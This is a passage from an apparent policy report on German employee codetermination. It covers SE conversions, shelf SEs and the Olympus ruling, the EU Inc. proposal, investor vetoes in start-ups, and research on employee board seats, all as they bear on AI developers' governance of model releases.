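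SAP asked the court to fill the gap by interpreting the rest of the agreement. The court refused because it could not tell which of several possible solutions the negotiators would have chosen. It also did not impose the fallback rules, since the law gives priority to negotiation. Those rules would not have met the Court of Justice's standard anyway, because they provide separate union seats only among the German members. If SAP wanted a smaller board, the two sides would have to negotiate again. The rest of the agreement remained in force, and the court rejected as inadmissible the unions' request to declare the reduction unlawful.

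The dispute had little immediate effect on SAP. According to the law firm Buse's *Co-determination in the SE*, the company said it had no plans to reduce the board, and neither union had a seat on it at the time. At other companies, the ruling protects a kind of board member who could matter in a safety dispute, the outside union official, who does not depend on the company's managers for a job. An engineer on the board who opposes a model release is legally protected against reprisals but still has to work with those managers.

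The ruling does not change the freezing effect. Buse says it directly affects only SEs that had a parity board when they converted, and points out that companies wanting to keep unions off their boards must convert before they reach the 1976 Act's threshold. The ruling may have given growing companies another reason to convert early.

### How many large SEs have parity

Gieseke counts 122 companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany that were SEs, or limited partnerships with an SE as the liable partner, at the end of 2022. Only 19 of them had a parity board, compared with 21 of 107 two years earlier. The 19 either had parity before they converted or belonged to groups with codetermination.

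None of the 35 limited partnerships had a parity board. The other 87 companies were ordinary SEs, and Gieseke also looks at 70 smaller ones:

| German employees of ordinary SEs | No employee seats | A third | Half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 to 2,000 | 33 | 37 | 0 | 70 |
| More than 2,000 | 52 | 16 | 19 | 87 |

Employees hold a third of the seats in 16 large SEs, which shows that companies do freeze codetermination at that level, but more large SEs have no employee seats at all. Together, the 103 large companies without parity employed at least 450,000 people in Germany.

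These numbers come from the same Jena research as the foundation's wider count, so they have the same strengths and weaknesses. They do not show why companies converted, since a company may have become an SE to expand abroad and frozen its employee seats as a side effect.

Most SEs are small companies. Teichmann cites 459 operating SEs in Germany at the end of 2021, of which 388 had no employee seats. Many of these would have had none as an AG or GmbH either, because they had fewer than 500 employees. Some may later grow past the thresholds, and the freezing effect will then matter.

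### The case for the SE

Lawyers who defend the SE point out that many member states have no codetermination or organise it differently, and that governments argued for years without agreeing on a single model. Teichmann sees negotiation as the solution, since each company and its employees can design a system that suits them. According to Buse, owners of family businesses often fear that a German parity board would upset a balance of power they have built up over many years.

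The SE also gives a company a legal form recognised across Europe and extends board representation to its employees in other EU countries. If an AG with 2,100 German and 900 French employees converted and the fallback rules applied, the French employees, who had no vote before, would normally get two of the six employee seats. An AI developer with research teams in Munich and Paris could therefore have a more representative board as an SE. Any engineers it had in London would still have no right to a seat, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

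Another attraction of conversion is a smaller board. An AG with more than 20,000 German employees must have twenty supervisory board members, but an SE can have twelve. Supporters expect a smaller board to discuss difficult matters more effectively. Employees keep the same share of the votes, but Gieseke objects that they often have only six representatives after a conversion instead of ten, which makes it harder to represent a varied workforce. If researchers, technicians, sales staff and union officials share six seats, there may be no room for somebody who understands model testing.

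These arguments are strongest for companies that already have employee seats and staff in several countries. They are weaker for a company that converts at 480 employees, because its workforce has almost nothing to bargain with. Gieseke found that 22 of the 68 ordinary SEs without parity operate almost entirely in Germany, so a European legal form can be of little practical use to them.

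## SEs founded without employees, and the plans to change the law

A company that converts into an SE normally keeps the employee board seats it has at that moment, so founders who want none have to convert early. A shelf SE (Vorrats-SE) is an SE with no business and no employees. A group can buy one ready-made and use it long after its workforce has passed the codetermination thresholds, so it has no need to convert early. The German government wants to stop companies from avoiding codetermination in this way, but the EU is negotiating a new company form that could make the shelf SE unnecessary.

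### How a shelf SE works

1. Companies without employees found an SE. There is nobody to hold the usual talks with, so registrars accept the SE without them. Specialist firms that already own an SE can produce more in series.
2. The SE stays idle until somebody needs it.
3. A group buys it and puts it to use, for example as the holding company at the top or as the liable partner in a limited partnership, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

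A holding SE does not remove employee seats in its subsidiaries. Suppose an AI developer is a GmbH with 2,300 employees in Germany and a parity board. If its owners transfer their shares to a shelf SE, the GmbH still needs its parity board. To remove the employee seats, the owners also convert the GmbH into a limited partnership with a second SE as the liable partner. The 1976 Act does not apply to the partnership because its liable partner is an SE, so the six employee seats disappear along with the GmbH's board.

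This structure can abolish existing employee seats, while early conversion only prevents new ones. If the employee members of the developer's board kept voting against model releases, the owners could probably get rid of the board within months.

### The Olympus case

The leading case concerns the European business of Olympus, the Japanese maker of endoscopes. In March 2013 two companies without employees founded a holding SE and registered it in the United Kingdom. The next day the SE became the sole shareholder of a holding GmbH in Hamburg, where employees had a third of the supervisory board seats. The SE then had the GmbH converted into a limited partnership, and the employees lost their seats. The SE became the only limited partner, and a second SE, which it owned, became the general partner.

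The partnership had several hundred employees, and its subsidiaries in several EU countries had several thousand, according to *News on the SE* (2025), a summary by the law firm Rödl & Partner. The group works council argued that the holding SE had to hold the talks it had skipped at its formation, because it controlled all these companies and their employees therefore counted as its own.

The case reached the Federal Labour Court, which leaned towards the works council's view. So did most earlier rulings and legal writers, according to Mondaq. The court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU, which decided the other way on 16 May 2024 (C-706/22). It ruled that if neither the founders of a holding SE nor their subsidiaries had employees, EU law does not require talks later merely because the SE has come to control companies with employees. The directive provides for talks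 before registration and contains no rule requiring them later in such a case.

On 26 November 2024 the Federal Labour Court rejected the works council's claim (1 ABR 37/20). The law requires new talks after a structural change, and the court could have extended this duty to shelf SEs only if Parliament had left them out by accident. It found no sign of this. It ruled the same way in two other cases that day.

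Oddly, an AG with 480 employees must negotiate with them before it converts, although they have no board seats to lose, while a group with several thousand employees and a codetermined board can avoid the talks by buying an SE. The best defence of the ruling is that governments argued over the directive for decades and agreed on talks at a single point in time, so judges who added a second point would be rewriting a political compromise. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that legal writers are divided and that some welcome the decision.

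### What remains of the ban on abuse

Mondaq's commentary says employees can still demand later talks in exceptional cases where the company has abused the law. After Olympus, it is not enough to show that an SE without employees now controls companies that have them.

The statutory presumption of abuse helps employees little. It covers only an SE's first year, so a firm that sells shelf SEs can avoid it by holding them for longer. Employees must then prove abuse themselves under the EU courts' general test, by showing both that the arrangement defeats the purpose of the rules and that its essential aim was to obtain an improper advantage. A company with foreign subsidiaries or a wish for a single board can cite these to counter the second point. Its internal emails might contradict that explanation, but a works council is unlikely to see them.

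The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) claims in *European Parliament recognises risks of 28th Company Regime* (2026) that over 67% of all SEs are empty shells, which companies use to get around governance rules and worker protection. The figure shows how common SEs without a business of their own are, but not how many of them avoid codetermination, because an empty SE may still be an unused shelf company or may control a group too small for employee board seats.

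### The government's plan of July 2026

On 2 July 2026, as part of its reform programme "For Economic Recovery and Employment", the German government announced that it would end the use of shelf SEs to circumvent codetermination. It published no draft bill or transitional rules. Legal 500's *Die EU Inc. als neue Herausforderung für die Unternehmensmitbestimmung* (19 November 2026) still refers only to the announcement.

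The coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats made a similar promise in 2021. It agreed to act against the freezing effect and to count more group employees under the One-Third Participation Act, but it broke up in 2024 without passing either reform.

Mondaq's commentary outlines three things the new law could do. It could define abuse more precisely, set special rules for activating a shelf company, or require talks as soon as an SE has a large enough workforce. The first is legally the safest, since the SE directive obliges member states to prevent misuse. For example, Parliament could presume abuse whenever a shelf SE of any age takes over a company with employee board seats and those seats then disappear, unless the company proves otherwise.

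A general duty to negotiate would be much riskier because it might conflict with EU law. Parliament could introduce one despite the Federal Labour Court's decision, because the court interpreted the existing Act, which Parliament can change. The Court of Justice held that the directive does not require later talks, but the operative part of its ruling does not state whether a member state may require them. If the directive settles conclusively when companies must negotiate, a German duty would conflict with it. According to Mondaq's commentary, it is doubtful that a far-reaching national rule would survive, and a comprehensive reform may need an amendment to the directive. Such an amendment would probably need the agreement of every member state, because the EU adopted the directive under a treaty article that requires unanimity.

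German law also cannot cover every SE. The SE Participation Act applies mainly to SEs with their seat in Germany, and the Olympus holding began in the United Kingdom. A group could put an Austrian SE on top of a German limited partnership, but it would have to run the holding company from Austria, because an SE must have its head office in the country where it is registered.

A duty to negotiate might achieve little. If the talks fail, the outcome depends on the board seats employees had before. An AI start-up that grew from ten people to 3,000 inside a shelf SE never had any, so the law would have to specify whose earlier seats count. The announced plan also doesn't cover companies that convert to an SE at 480 employees after real negotiations, and companies could still use a Dutch B.V. as liable partner. Mondaq's commentary mentions the limited partnership as an alternative for companies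 that worry about the reform. It adds that bringing SE projects forward may be advisable, so the announcement could lead to more shelf SEs before any law takes effect.

### Proposals to change who is counted

Other reformers want to rewrite the codetermination laws themselves, which Parliament can do without touching the SE directive.

Sick, of the Hans Böckler Foundation, wants to close the gaps in the One-Third Participation Act of 2004. If it counted subsidiaries' employees as the 1976 Act does, a parent with 1,400 employees spread over three subsidiaries would have to give employees a third of its supervisory board seats, even without control agreements. Sick estimates that closing all the gaps could bring up to 1,500 more companies under the Act. For growing AI companies, these changes would probably matter more than the shelf SE reform, because they would apply at the size where the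 first employee seat is due.

The foundation also published a draft bill in 2021 that would extend codetermination to companies formed under foreign law, such as a B.V. that acts as the liable partner of a German partnership. Opponents can invoke freedom of establishment, which entitles a company formed in one member state to do business in the others. In a 2002 case about a Dutch company called Überseering, the Court of Justice accepted that protecting employees can sometimes justify restricting this freedom. The dispute is over whether that protection requires board seats, which is not obvious because many member states manage without them.

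As a compromise, Behme would count employees abroad but raise the codetermination thresholds to perhaps 1,000 and 5,000. The higher thresholds are meant to limit codetermination to large companies and make the wider count acceptable to business. He would also raise the thresholds that determine the size of the board, and wants clear criteria so that companies and courts spend less time disputing which rules apply. The table applies his example figures to four AI developers, each an AG or GmbH.

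| Employees in Germany | Employees abroad | Seats today | Seats under Behme's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | A third | None |
| 600 | 600 | A third | A third |
| 2,300 | 400 | Half | A third |
| 900 | 4,500 | A third | Half |

Under the plan, a company with mostly German staff would often have fewer employee seats than now, while an international developer run from Munich would have more. The plan alone would not change the rules for SEs, so a company that would need a parity board because of its engineers in London could still convert to an SE first.

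### EU Inc.

On 18 March 2026 the European Commission proposed a new type of limited liability company, the EU Inc., in *28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework* (COM(2026) 321 final). The "28th regime" is a set of company rules that would exist alongside those of the 27 member states. Founders could register an EU Inc. online within 48 hours, with a minimum capital of €1, according to *Planul perfect al Comisiei pentru start-upuri se destramă*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. The conditions for an SE are much stricter.

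Under Article 12, a newly founded EU Inc. follows the employee participation law of the country where it has its registered office. Founders may choose that country freely, and the headquarters can be in a different one. An AI developer could therefore register in Estonia, where employees of private companies have no legal right to board seats, and employ 2,300 people in Munich without any employees on its board.

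German founders can already do something similar by registering a foreign company and working in Germany through a branch. EU Inc. would make this cheaper, and investors would not have to learn an unfamiliar national form. It would be harder for the owners of an existing GmbH, because the proposal refers to existing EU safeguards for cross-border conversions, mergers and divisions. Under these, a company generally has to negotiate employee participation once it has four fifths of the number of employees that triggers employee board seats in its home country, which means 400 in Germany.

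Even an EU Inc. registered in Munich might have no employee seats, because the German codetermination laws do not list EU Inc. among the legal forms they cover. According to Legal 500's article, it is unsettled whether Article 12 would apply the German laws directly or whether Parliament would first have to amend them. Adding EU Inc. to the list in each Act would remove the doubt, but only for companies that register in Germany.

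Antena 3 reports that works councils, working hours, dismissal protection and collective bargaining would still follow the law of the country where employees work.

### The dispute in Brussels

In July the German government also said it would press for an EU Inc. that does not undermine national codetermination. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its negotiating position on 23 October. According to *EU Inc* (2026), by the Irish law firm Matheson, the position keeps the registered-office rule and adds an optional mechanism for member states. This mechanism applies when an EU Inc. from another country has enough staff in a local branch to pass the national threshold. By the end of the following financial year, the company must either move those employees into a local EU Inc. subsidiary or change its articles to give them the participation rights they would have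 under national law.

Most companies would presumably choose the subsidiary. If Germany adopted the mechanism, the Estonian developer's 2,300 Munich employees could have half the seats on a German subsidiary's board, while the parent's managers in Estonia decided what to release. A company might also avoid the mechanism by employing its German staff through a limited partnership, because the mechanism, as Matheson describes it, concerns branches.

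The Parliament's rapporteur, the German Social Democrat René Repasi, wants to go further. His *Draft Report* (Repasi, 2026) warned that founders could choose the most convenient rules if a company's registered office had no genuine link to its activity. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the June 2026 draft would base participation rights on where the employees work and apply the highest applicable level of protection if they worked in several countries. If this did not settle which rules apply, the company would have to negotiate as an SE does. The Munich employees would get half the seats on the developer's own board.

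His draft would also create a steward-owned version of EU Inc., which separates control of a company from the right to its profits. An AI developer could use it to protect its stated mission from investors, although the people in control would not have to be employees. The draft excludes seven industries with a high risk of labour abuses, such as construction and meat processing, but not AI.

Unions support stricter rules. The ETUC wanted the EU to close the loopholes in the SE before creating anything new, and protested in Brussels and Strasbourg in September and October. *EU Inc. Trades Worker Rights for Silicon Valley Fantasy*, a critique in the politics journal *Social Europe*, argues that the proposal repeats the flaw of the shelf SE and sets off a race to the bottom. It also objects that EU Inc. offers employees share schemes instead of participation, with uncertain returns and no guaranteed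 votes. This is a fair point about control, though many start-up employees might well prefer the shares.

Founders care most about the free choice of registered office. The campaign group EU-INC wants them to be able to register in any member state, wherever their team works, without the host country blocking them or requiring its own authorisation. BusinessEurope (2026), the European employers' federation, opposes any requirement that a company's head office and registered office be in the same country. The argument for both demands is that 27 sets of company law make cross-border growth expensive and deter investors. According to Antena 3, leaders of the founders' campaign complain that months of negotiation are stripping the reform of its substance.

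The German employers' federation BDA (2026) defends Article 12, arguing that each country's rules on board seats work only in their national setting and that Article 114 of the EU treaty, the legal basis of the proposal, does not allow the EU to harmonise them. The second argument has some force, because Article 114 expressly excludes measures on the rights and interests of employees.

The BDA also points out that disputes over employee participation have prevented agreement on earlier company forms, and concludes that the regulation should not address the subject. In his draft, Repasi draws the opposite lesson, blaming the collapse of two earlier proposals, for a European private company and for single-member companies, largely on their lack of social safeguards.

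The Parliament's legal affairs committee called off the vote on Repasi's draft twice and planned to try again on 5 November, according to Euronews' *Zwischen Arbeitnehmerschutz und Gründergeist* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) does not mention EU Inc. among the important legislative votes at the full Parliament's session in late November. Negotiations with the Council can begin only once the Parliament has a position. The Council wants 21 months between the regulation's entry into force and its application, so even if it entered into force at the start of 2027, nobody could found an EU Inc. before October 2028.

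## Which technology and AI companies in Germany have employee seats

Germany's large listed technology companies have employee representatives on their supervisory boards, usually in half the seats. The best-known AI companies are younger and mostly private, and none is known to have employee representatives on a supervisory board. Some are too small for the law to apply, and others became an SE early. In AI companies that are still GmbHs, investors usually hold the vetoes that a supervisory board would hold in an AG.

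### Eleven companies compared

The table gives staff in Germany as a range because the thresholds matter more here than the exact number. The last column gives the date of the information in each row. "Not disclosed" marks details that private companies do not usually announce.

| Company | Legal form | Employees in Germany | Board | Employee seats | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP (business software) | SE | More than 20,000 | Supervisory board of 18 | 9 (half) | 2025 |
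| Siemens (industrial technology) | AG | More than 20,000 | Supervisory board of 20 | 10 (half) | 2025 |
| Infineon (computer chips) | AG | More than 10,000 | Supervisory board of 16 | 8 (half) | 2025 |
| Deutsche Telekom (telecoms) | AG | More than 20,000 | Supervisory board of 20 | 10 (half) | 2025 |
| Zalando (online fashion) | SE | More than 2,000 | Supervisory board of 9 | 3 (a third) | 2024 |
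| Delivery Hero (food delivery) | SE | More than 500 | Supervisory board of 6 | 3 (half) | 2023 |
| Celonis (business process software) | SE | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2025 |
| DeepL (machine translation) | SE | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2025 |
| Helsing (military AI) | GmbH | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 2025 |
| Aleph Alpha (AI for governments and companies) | GmbH | Fewer than 500 | Not disclosed | None required | 2026 |
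| Black Forest Labs (image generation) | US corporation working from Freiburg | Fewer than 500 | Not disclosed | None required | 2025 |

The 1976 Act gave employees half the seats at Siemens, Infineon and Deutsche Telekom. Employees also held half the seats at SAP before it became an SE, and the courts have since protected the separate ballot for its union seats. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that SAP was considering at least 10,000 job cuts, according to the stock-market article *Cohere und Aleph Alpha* (2026), and SAP did not comment. Such cuts would not by themselves reduce the number of employee seats, because SAP's involvement agreement sets it.

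Zalando and Delivery Hero are both SEs, but employees hold a third of the board seats at Zalando and half at Delivery Hero. Zalando employs more than 2,000 people in Germany, so as an AG it would have to give employees half the seats. Delivery Hero's three employee members cannot outvote three united shareholder members, because the chair of an SE board can break a tie.

According to Sick, 61% of consulting and IT companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany had a parity board at the end of 2022, which is close to the national average. Another 31% lawfully avoided one through their legal structure, compared with about 24% across all industries, and 8% ignored the law, about half the general rate.

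Most of the employee seats in the table are at companies that apply AI rather than develop the most capable models. SAP's AI assistant, for example, relies heavily on other companies' language models. SAP's board can ask how the company tests a model before building it into payroll software, but the model's developer has already decided how to train it and whether to release it.

### Are AI start-ups simply too small?

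Size explains the lack of employee seats at most AI start-ups, since a typical one has a few dozen employees and will never reach 500. It explains less about the largest start-ups, which matter most for safety.

Black Forest Labs and Aleph Alpha don't have to give their employees any supervisory board seats because each has fewer than 500 employees. Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models, had fewer than 100 in 2025. Aleph Alpha, once seen as Germany's answer to OpenAI, has a few hundred. It was still a GmbH when it signed its merger agreement with Cohere in September 2026, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026).

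Helsing, which develops AI for drones and other weapons, is near the 500-employee threshold for board seats. It has grown to several hundred employees in several European countries, but only those in Germany count. In June 2025 it agreed to buy the German aircraft maker Grob, which has a few hundred employees. Grob's staff count towards Helsing's threshold only if the companies have a control agreement or Grob is formally integrated into Helsing. Otherwise, Helsing's German group could have well over 500 employees without having to give them seats.

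Celonis and DeepL both became SEs when they were much smaller than they are now, so their employees probably have board seats only if the company agreed to them. Celonis has about 3,000 employees worldwide and DeepL roughly 1,000. Celonis very probably has more than 500 in Germany, and DeepL may too. If they were GmbHs, a German workforce of that size would entitle employees to a third of the seats.

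These five companies are prominent examples and do not show how common each position is. They suggest that an AI company's small size protects it from codetermination only for a while, and that some founders set up a permanent way to avoid it before the company grows too large. This is hard to check from outside because unlisted companies publish much less about their boards, and Gieseke found that only 19% of the large SEs without a parity board were listed on a stock exchange.

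### How investors govern a start-up

Investors can limit what the managers of an AI start-up decide even if it has no supervisory board. When venture capital funds invest in a GmbH, they negotiate a shareholders' agreement with the founders that sets out who may decide what. The agreement usually also provides for a Beirat, or advisory board, which the law firm Orrick's guide for founders and investors, *Beiräte in deutschen Start-ups* (2024), describes as standard in start-ups with venture capital. Despite its name, the Beirat can usually block decisions as well as give advice.

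The founders and investors normally divide the vetoes between two bodies. Fundamental matters, such as issuing new shares or changing the Beirat's powers, go to the shareholders' meeting, where they often need the consent of a set majority of the investors' preferred shares. Operational matters go to the Beirat. Its list typically includes:

- hiring key staff and setting up employee share schemes
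- large investments and important cooperation agreements
- buying other companies or entering foreign markets
- deals with people close to the company

The list resembles the one that an AG's supervisory board must have. Orrick finds that German start-ups often have longer and more detailed lists than American ones. It warns against including everyday business, because speed is one of a start-up's main assets, and says something is wrong if founders have to ask for consent several times a month.

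Some advisory boards can also appoint and dismiss the managing directors. German lawyers call these "strong" boards, and Orrick's study of start-ups' articles of association found them mainly at companies in later financing rounds. The articles must grant this power, and the company must file a list of the board's members with the commercial register. The public can therefore look up who can remove the company's managers, which isn't possible for most private AI developers.

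Shareholders could set up a voluntary supervisory board instead, but few start-ups do, because the Stock Corporation Act's strict liability rules would then apply unless the articles exclude them. Orrick advises founders to state in the articles that the Beirat is not a supervisory board, and to avoid the word "supervision" when describing its work. Insolvency administrators have sued Beirat members, arguing that the members had in fact supervised the managers and should be liable like supervisory board members.

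| | Supervisory board of an AG | Beirat of a start-up GmbH |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Shareholder members and, above the thresholds, employee members | Founders and investors, later often independent experts |
| Whose interests they serve | The company interest | The company's interests, but members may also pursue those of the shareholder who appointed them |
| Instructions from shareholders | Not binding | Binding |
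| Passing on confidential information | Not to works councils or unions | Allowed to the shareholder who appointed the member |
| Liability to the company | Includes ordinary negligence | Usually limited to intent and gross negligence |
| Effect of consent on the managers' liability | Does not protect them | Can protect them |

An investor's representative on a Beirat is much freer to share what they learn in meetings than an employee on a supervisory board. If a model fails a safety test, a fund's partner who hears about it at a Beirat meeting may tell the fund, but an employee on an AG's supervisory board who told the works council could be committing a crime.

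### Who can stop a release in a start-up

Suppose an AI developer is a GmbH with 300 employees. Its founders hold 55% of the votes and two funds hold the rest. The Beirat has five members: two founders, two investors and an independent expert. The shareholders' agreement requires the consent of a majority of the Beirat, including at least one investor, for any contract worth more than €5 million.

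The founders want to rent €20 million of computing power to train a larger model. They need one investor's vote, so the two investors can block the project together. Once the model is trained, releasing it costs very little, and the usual list of consent matters does not mention product releases. The founders can then release the model even if it failed a test and both investors object. The investors could ask the shareholders' meeting to forbid the release, but the founders would outvote them.

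The investors could have prevented this by putting major releases on the list when they invested. They have the bargaining power to do so, particularly if the company needs their money, though they may lack a reason. A fund loses money if a dangerous product ruins the company, but not if the harm falls on strangers who never sue. The investors' veto therefore protects the public only as far as the public's interests overlap with their own.

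The employees cannot block either decision. An engineer who knows about the failed test can tell the founders or an investor, but has no right to be heard by the Beirat.

Competition law puts some limits on investors. Orrick notes that if a single investor can block the business plan or the appointment of a managing director, that can amount to control of the company, and the competition authority may have to approve the investment. Investors who also compete with the start-up may have to leave meetings during discussions of technology or prices. This could happen in AI, where technology companies often finance developers. An investor that trains its own models might have to miss the discussion of a failed safety test, even though it is probably well able to judge the result.

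Investors could keep control even after employees gain seats. When the company grows large enough to need a supervisory board, it can probably keep the Beirat as long as the Beirat takes over none of the new board's statutory powers. Below the parity threshold, those powers do not include appointing the managing directors, so the shareholders can leave that to the Beirat. The investors could then keep choosing the managing directors without employee representatives taking part.

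### Aleph Alpha changes hands

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, is the clearest German example of investors' influence over an AI developer. In late 2023 it announced more than $500 million from investors including SAP, Bosch's venture fund and the Schwarz Group, owner of the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. Part of that sum consisted of research and business commitments. In September 2024 it stopped trying to build ever-larger language models and concentrated on software that can run other companies' models.

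The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that the Schwarz Group, which held a little over 20% of Aleph Alpha, gained increasing influence over strategy and staff appointments. A former head of Lidl's online business joined the founder, Jonas Andrulis, as joint chief executive in August 2025, and by October Andrulis had to give up the post. A shareholder with a fifth of the votes cannot force such a change alone, so the Schwarz Group presumably had contractual rights or the support of other investors. Employees would have had a vote on who ran the company if it had a parity board, but Aleph Alpha was too small to be required to have one.

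In April 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere agreed to buy Aleph Alpha, and the Schwarz Group promised to invest $600 million in Cohere. Reuters' *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* cites a Handelsblatt report that Cohere's shareholders would receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. The companies signed the final agreement in September. Cohere (2026) said that the combined company would have more than 1,000 employees across North America and Europe and headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and would keep Heidelberg as a research centre. Cohere expected to complete the deal by the end of the year if regulators approved.

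Cohere and Aleph Alpha together have more than 1,000 employees, but those in Canada do not count toward the 500 that a company must exceed before its staff get a third of the supervisory board seats in Germany. If the German workforce later passed 500, it would get seats on the board of a German subsidiary. Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach is to become chief research officer of all of Cohere, so the parent would probably decide even a research strategy drawn up in Heidelberg.

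In November the German government announced that it would buy a stake in Cohere for one euro, with far-reaching special rights that give it the kind of influence employees lack. According to dpa-AFX's *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (2026), a digital ministry spokesperson said that Cohere had committed to making Germany more competitive in AI and to securing jobs, research and investment there. The ministry was also considering a larger stake.

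Employees and unions might have asked for much the same promises on jobs. The stated commitments concern Germany's economy and its independence from foreign technology, and do not mention employee seats or the safety of Cohere's models. But they show that an outsider with almost no money at stake can obtain contractual rights over an AI company if the outsider has something the company wants. The government is an important customer for Cohere, which sells mainly to public authorities and regulated industries.

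### Microsoft Deutschland and other foreign subsidiaries

Foreign technology companies usually operate in Germany through a GmbH, which is subject to the same thresholds as a German-owned one.

Sick lists Microsoft Deutschland among the large companies that illegally fail to apply the codetermination laws, along with IKEA, Burger King and others. This category covers companies with no employee seats, companies that give employees a third of the seats when the law requires half, and companies whose parity board is at the wrong level of the group. The list does not include which of these applies to Microsoft, or how many people it employs in Germany. It describes the situation at the end of 2022 and is based on the judgement of researchers, not a court.

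Microsoft may therefore have an explanation, for instance that it counts its staff differently. The works council or a union represented in the company could settle the question by starting status proceedings. Section 35a of the GmbH Act requires a company's business letters, including emails, to name the chair of its supervisory board if it has one. A customer can therefore often tell from an email's footer whether a GmbH has such a board, but not who else sits on it.

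Foreign groups can also arrange their German business so that no parity board is required. If an American company directly owns two German GmbHs with 1,200 employees each, the 1976 Act does not count their employees together, because no German company stands above both. Employees are instead entitled to a third of the seats on each GmbH's own board.

Many leading AI developers employ far fewer people in Germany than these thresholds require. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose Munich for a German office in 2025, but such offices mainly serve customers and are almost certainly too small for employee seats.

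### Why a subsidiary's board cannot control its parent

Even a full parity board at a German subsidiary would have little influence on an AI model developed abroad. The board supervises the subsidiary's managing directors, who did not train the model, test it or decide to release it.

Suppose an American developer has a German GmbH with 2,300 employees, most of them in sales and customer support. The parent plans to release a model worldwide even though the model failed a safety test. The six employee members of the GmbH's supervisory board want to stop the release.

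They can start by demanding a report on the company's relations with its parent and on events at the parent that could significantly affect the company. A failed test of the product the GmbH sells might well count as such an event. But the managing directors can report only what they know, and the parent may not have told them about the test. The board has no right to question the parent's engineers or inspect its records.

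The employee members could then try to put the sale of new models in Germany on the consent list. They would need the vote of at least one of the six shareholder members, all chosen by the parent. If they got it and the board refused consent, the managing directors could turn to the shareholders' meeting, which consists of the parent alone. The parent could override the refusal the same day and replace the member who had voted with the employees.

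Even if a refusal survived all this, it would stop only the German sales team. Customers in Germany could still buy access on the parent's website, as they could if the parent had no German company. The parent might lose some sales to large customers who want local support.

The subsidiary's board matters more when the work happens in Germany. If the GmbH ran a research laboratory in Munich that trained models for the group, the supervisory board could oversee the safety of that work and require management to get its consent for especially risky training runs. The parent could still override a refusal or move the project to another country. Employee members who wanted to keep the laboratory open would have to weigh the possibility of a move before voting against a run.

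## What studies and scandals show about employee seats

Most research on codetermination concerns wages, investment, profits and share prices. It is indirectly relevant to AI safety because it indicates how much employee seats change a company's decisions and whether they harm the company in the ways founders fear. The scandals at Volkswagen, which had a parity board, and Wirecard, whose board had no employee members, are more relevant to the question of hidden harm, but two cases aren't enough to answer it.

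### An experiment created by Parliament

Companies with employee seats are usually larger than those without, so a simple comparison cannot separate the effect of the seats from the effect of size. Researchers can get around this by comparing small AGs registered just before the 1994 cut-off, which had to keep a third of the seats for employees, with those registered just after it, which did not.

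*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021) compares AGs registered in the two years before the cut-off with those registered in the two years after it. It links social security records to company accounts and includes only companies based in western Germany with at least ten full-time employees. The wage data run to 2014, and the accounts cover 2006 to 2014.

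The comparison depends on owners not having delayed registration to come under the new rule. They had little chance to do so, because the political parties reached the compromise in late May 1994 and the cut-off followed in August. The economists found no jump in registrations after the cut-off and no change in the mix of industries. Older AGs also could not escape the old rule by registering again as new ones.

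The rule changed who sat on the boards. Among listed AGs with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29.9% of the seats in companies founded before 1994 and 3.0% in those founded afterwards. The 3.0% is probably a measurement error.

Older companies might still differ from younger ones for reasons unrelated to their boards. The economists therefore also looked at GmbHs, whose rules did not change in 1994, and calculated:

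effect of employee seats = (older AGs − younger AGs) − (older GmbHs − younger GmbHs)

If older companies generally paid 2% more than younger ones, the second bracket would remove that difference.

### Wages, capital and profits

Many economists expected employee seats to reduce investment. Suppose an AI developer spends €100 million on specialised computers that it could resell only at a loss. Once it has bought them, employees with more power over the company could demand higher wages, and the owners could not easily get their money back. Owners who foresee this would buy fewer computers. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In 1979 Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that it would cause codetermination to shrink the country's capital stock.

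The 1994 comparison gives no support to that prediction:

| Outcome | AGs with a third of the seats for employees | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for comparable workers | 0.4% to 2.3% higher | Could be zero; the comparison among AGs rules out more than about 4% |
| Fixed assets per employee | Roughly 55% to 80% higher | Significant at the 5% or 10% level, with very wide margins |
| Value added per employee | 2% to 8% higher | Could be zero |
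| Profitability | No measurable difference | No data on dividends or company valuations |
| Survival for 20 years | About half survive in both groups | No lasting difference |

Jäger and colleagues also tested whether board seats gave employees a larger share of the company's success. In both groups, a company with 10% higher value added per employee paid its staff only about 0.7% more, and board seats did not measurably change this.

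The result on capital is the most surprising and the least precise. The true difference could be close to zero, or the older AGs could have more than twice as much capital per employee. In a 2019 draft with a larger sample, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining also found that value added per employee was 16% to 21% higher, but most of that gain disappeared in the published version. It is safer to conclude that giving employees a third of the seats did not deter investment than that it increased investment by half.

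Fixed assets are also an imperfect measure of investment in AI, because they cover the buildings, machines and patents a company owns, while many AI developers rent their computing power. Judging whether employee board members would deter the venture funds that pay for that computing power requires other evidence, and the companies studied were mostly small, unlisted AGs.

Two 2022 reviews, written by some of the same economists, address why employee seats change so little. In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer's first explanation is that the laws give employees little authority. They add that countries with such laws already have many informal ways for staff to be heard, and that unions and collective bargaining may serve some of the same purposes.

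### Why this evidence does not settle the case of parity

The 1994 reform cut employees' share of board seats from a third to none, in companies that nearly all had fewer than 500 staff. Shareholder members had a secure majority on all these boards. Parity boards are found in companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, and there one shareholder member who changes sides can decide the vote. The results therefore apply best to an AI developer that has just passed 500 employees, and may not carry over to one the size of SAP.

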